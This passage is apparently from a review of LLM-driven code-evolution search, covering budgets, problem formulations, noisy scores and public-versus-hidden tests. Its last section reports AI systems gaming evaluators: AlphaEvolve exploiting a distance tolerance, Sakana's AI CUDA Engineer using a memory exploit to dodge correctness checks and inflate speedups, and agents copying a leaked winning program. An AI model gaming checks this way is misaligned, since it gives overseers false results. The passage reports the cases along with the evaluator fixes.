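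The ranking can also depend on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks with different numbers of runs and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, searches of the usual length used iterations that would have helped more in new runs.

This makes sense if gains shrink quickly within each run. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares searches for better ways to compress the memory that a language model uses while reading. OpenEvolve and AIDE made most of their gains with their first two programs, then added only 3.6 and 3.1 points, respectively, with the next eight. A method that changed one design assumption at a time improved more steadily but reached about the same final score.

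### Raising the ceiling

When several methods reach the same score, changing the problem can help more than changing the search. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find the smallest possible upper bound on a constant in an uncertainty inequality. Earlier work derived a bound of 0.3523 from a function with four adjustable terms. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same value.

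Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as search had under the old one. In landscape terms, it added better candidates and made them easier to reach.

Restricting the candidates also lowers the highest score a search can reach. When the researchers limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit. When very different methods stop at the same score, they may therefore have reached the limit of the formulation. If so, more search won't raise the score, but a mathematician might by changing the formulation.

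### Selecting on noisy scores

Some evaluators give a different score each time they test the same program. Gideoni and colleagues studied this with agent designs, which are programs that combine several language-model calls to answer a question. The evaluator tested each design three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers then tested the selected designs on the 2025 questions.

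Every design the searches selected lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the two years. A simple design that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer lost only about five, and beat them all on the 2025 questions. Some of the loss probably came from harder questions, but the searches had also selected designs with lucky scores.

Gideoni and colleagues calculate that reducing the typical error to half a point would take more than 60 tests of each question, which implies an error of about 2.2 points with three tests. If a search tests 50 equally good designs this way, the highest score will be about five points too high on average, close to the extra loss that the selected designs suffered.

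A lucky score can also stop a climb. If the current best design's stored score is five points too high, a design that is truly two points better has only about a 1 in 11 chance of replacing it. Unlike on LeadingOnes, a single small change usually can't raise the design's true score to match the inflated one.

Because testing every design 60 times would be expensive, the researchers tested all the designs briefly and retested only the top 20%. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every design more thoroughly. They also selected the design most likely to beat the others in a single run, rather than the one with the highest average. With these changes, independent sampling found a design about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

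### Gains that disappear on new tests

Even a precise score can mislead if the tests cover only part of the task. AtCoder contests have public tests, which a search can use, and hidden tests, which decide the official result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of their contest searches on the hidden tests. In nine, the program with the best public score did worse on the hidden tests than the starting program.

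Six of these losses were under 70 rating points, but the other three were between about 500 and 2,000. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had raised the public score. Gideoni and colleagues also found that both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder problems, but they compared the methods on the public tests, so the mismatch between public and hidden scores weakens that result too.

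Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, compared three code-evolution frameworks on developing programs that find the short DNA patterns proteins bind to. Each framework scored its programs on 15 synthetic cases during the search. Smith then tested selected programs on real data for 53 proteins, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best programs from OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both scored 0.862, and mid-run programs from ShinkaEvolve scored between 0.852 and 0.856. OpenEvolve reached 0.850 after ten evaluations but didn't peak until about the thousandth.

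Programs from the end of these searches did far worse. Their search scores were close to 1, but on real data they scored between 0.58 and 0.60 or found no patterns. Search scores had kept rising after results on real data stopped improving, much as happens when policies over-optimise a reward model.

Smith also tested ten versions of an agent that revised its own program 15 times. Seven failed to beat the expected best of 15 independent attempts. The simplest version, which saw only the task and its last attempt, had an average best score of 0.89, compared with about 0.85. But on real data, its best program scored 0.874, and the best of 197 independent attempts scored 0.876. Building on earlier attempts raised the search score without clearly improving the programs.

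Independent attempts could fail in the same way. In one of Smith's two groups of attempts, the program with the highest search score did badly on real data. Drawing more attempts from this group made the search more likely to select that program, which lowered the expected result on real data. The study has one author and covers one task, and the frameworks ran for different lengths of time, so its results can't be used to rank the frameworks. The collapse at high search scores is more convincing because it appeared in several kinds of search.

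### Searches that exploit the evaluator

A search can also raise its score through a fault in the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and Terence Tao described one such fault in a blog post about the work. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place.

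The tolerance had created a high peak where the mathematical problem has none. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error. The team took a similar precaution with the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would miss it passing through a wall in between. The team's evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This can undervalue a good shape, but it prevents a shape from gaining score by passing through walls between checks.

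In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves code for graphics processors, had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Programmers outside the company tested the code and found that some of the claimed speedups were false. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the evaluator to close the loophole.

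Simple searches find such faults too. Beck and colleagues saw programs exploit their evaluators and added checks on the type and value of each program's output.

The fault can also lie outside the scoring code. In Smith's study, a data leak let two supposedly independent agents read the study's leaderboard, and both submitted copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted the records of all 36 attempts from that period and calculated the results from the 88 earlier ones.
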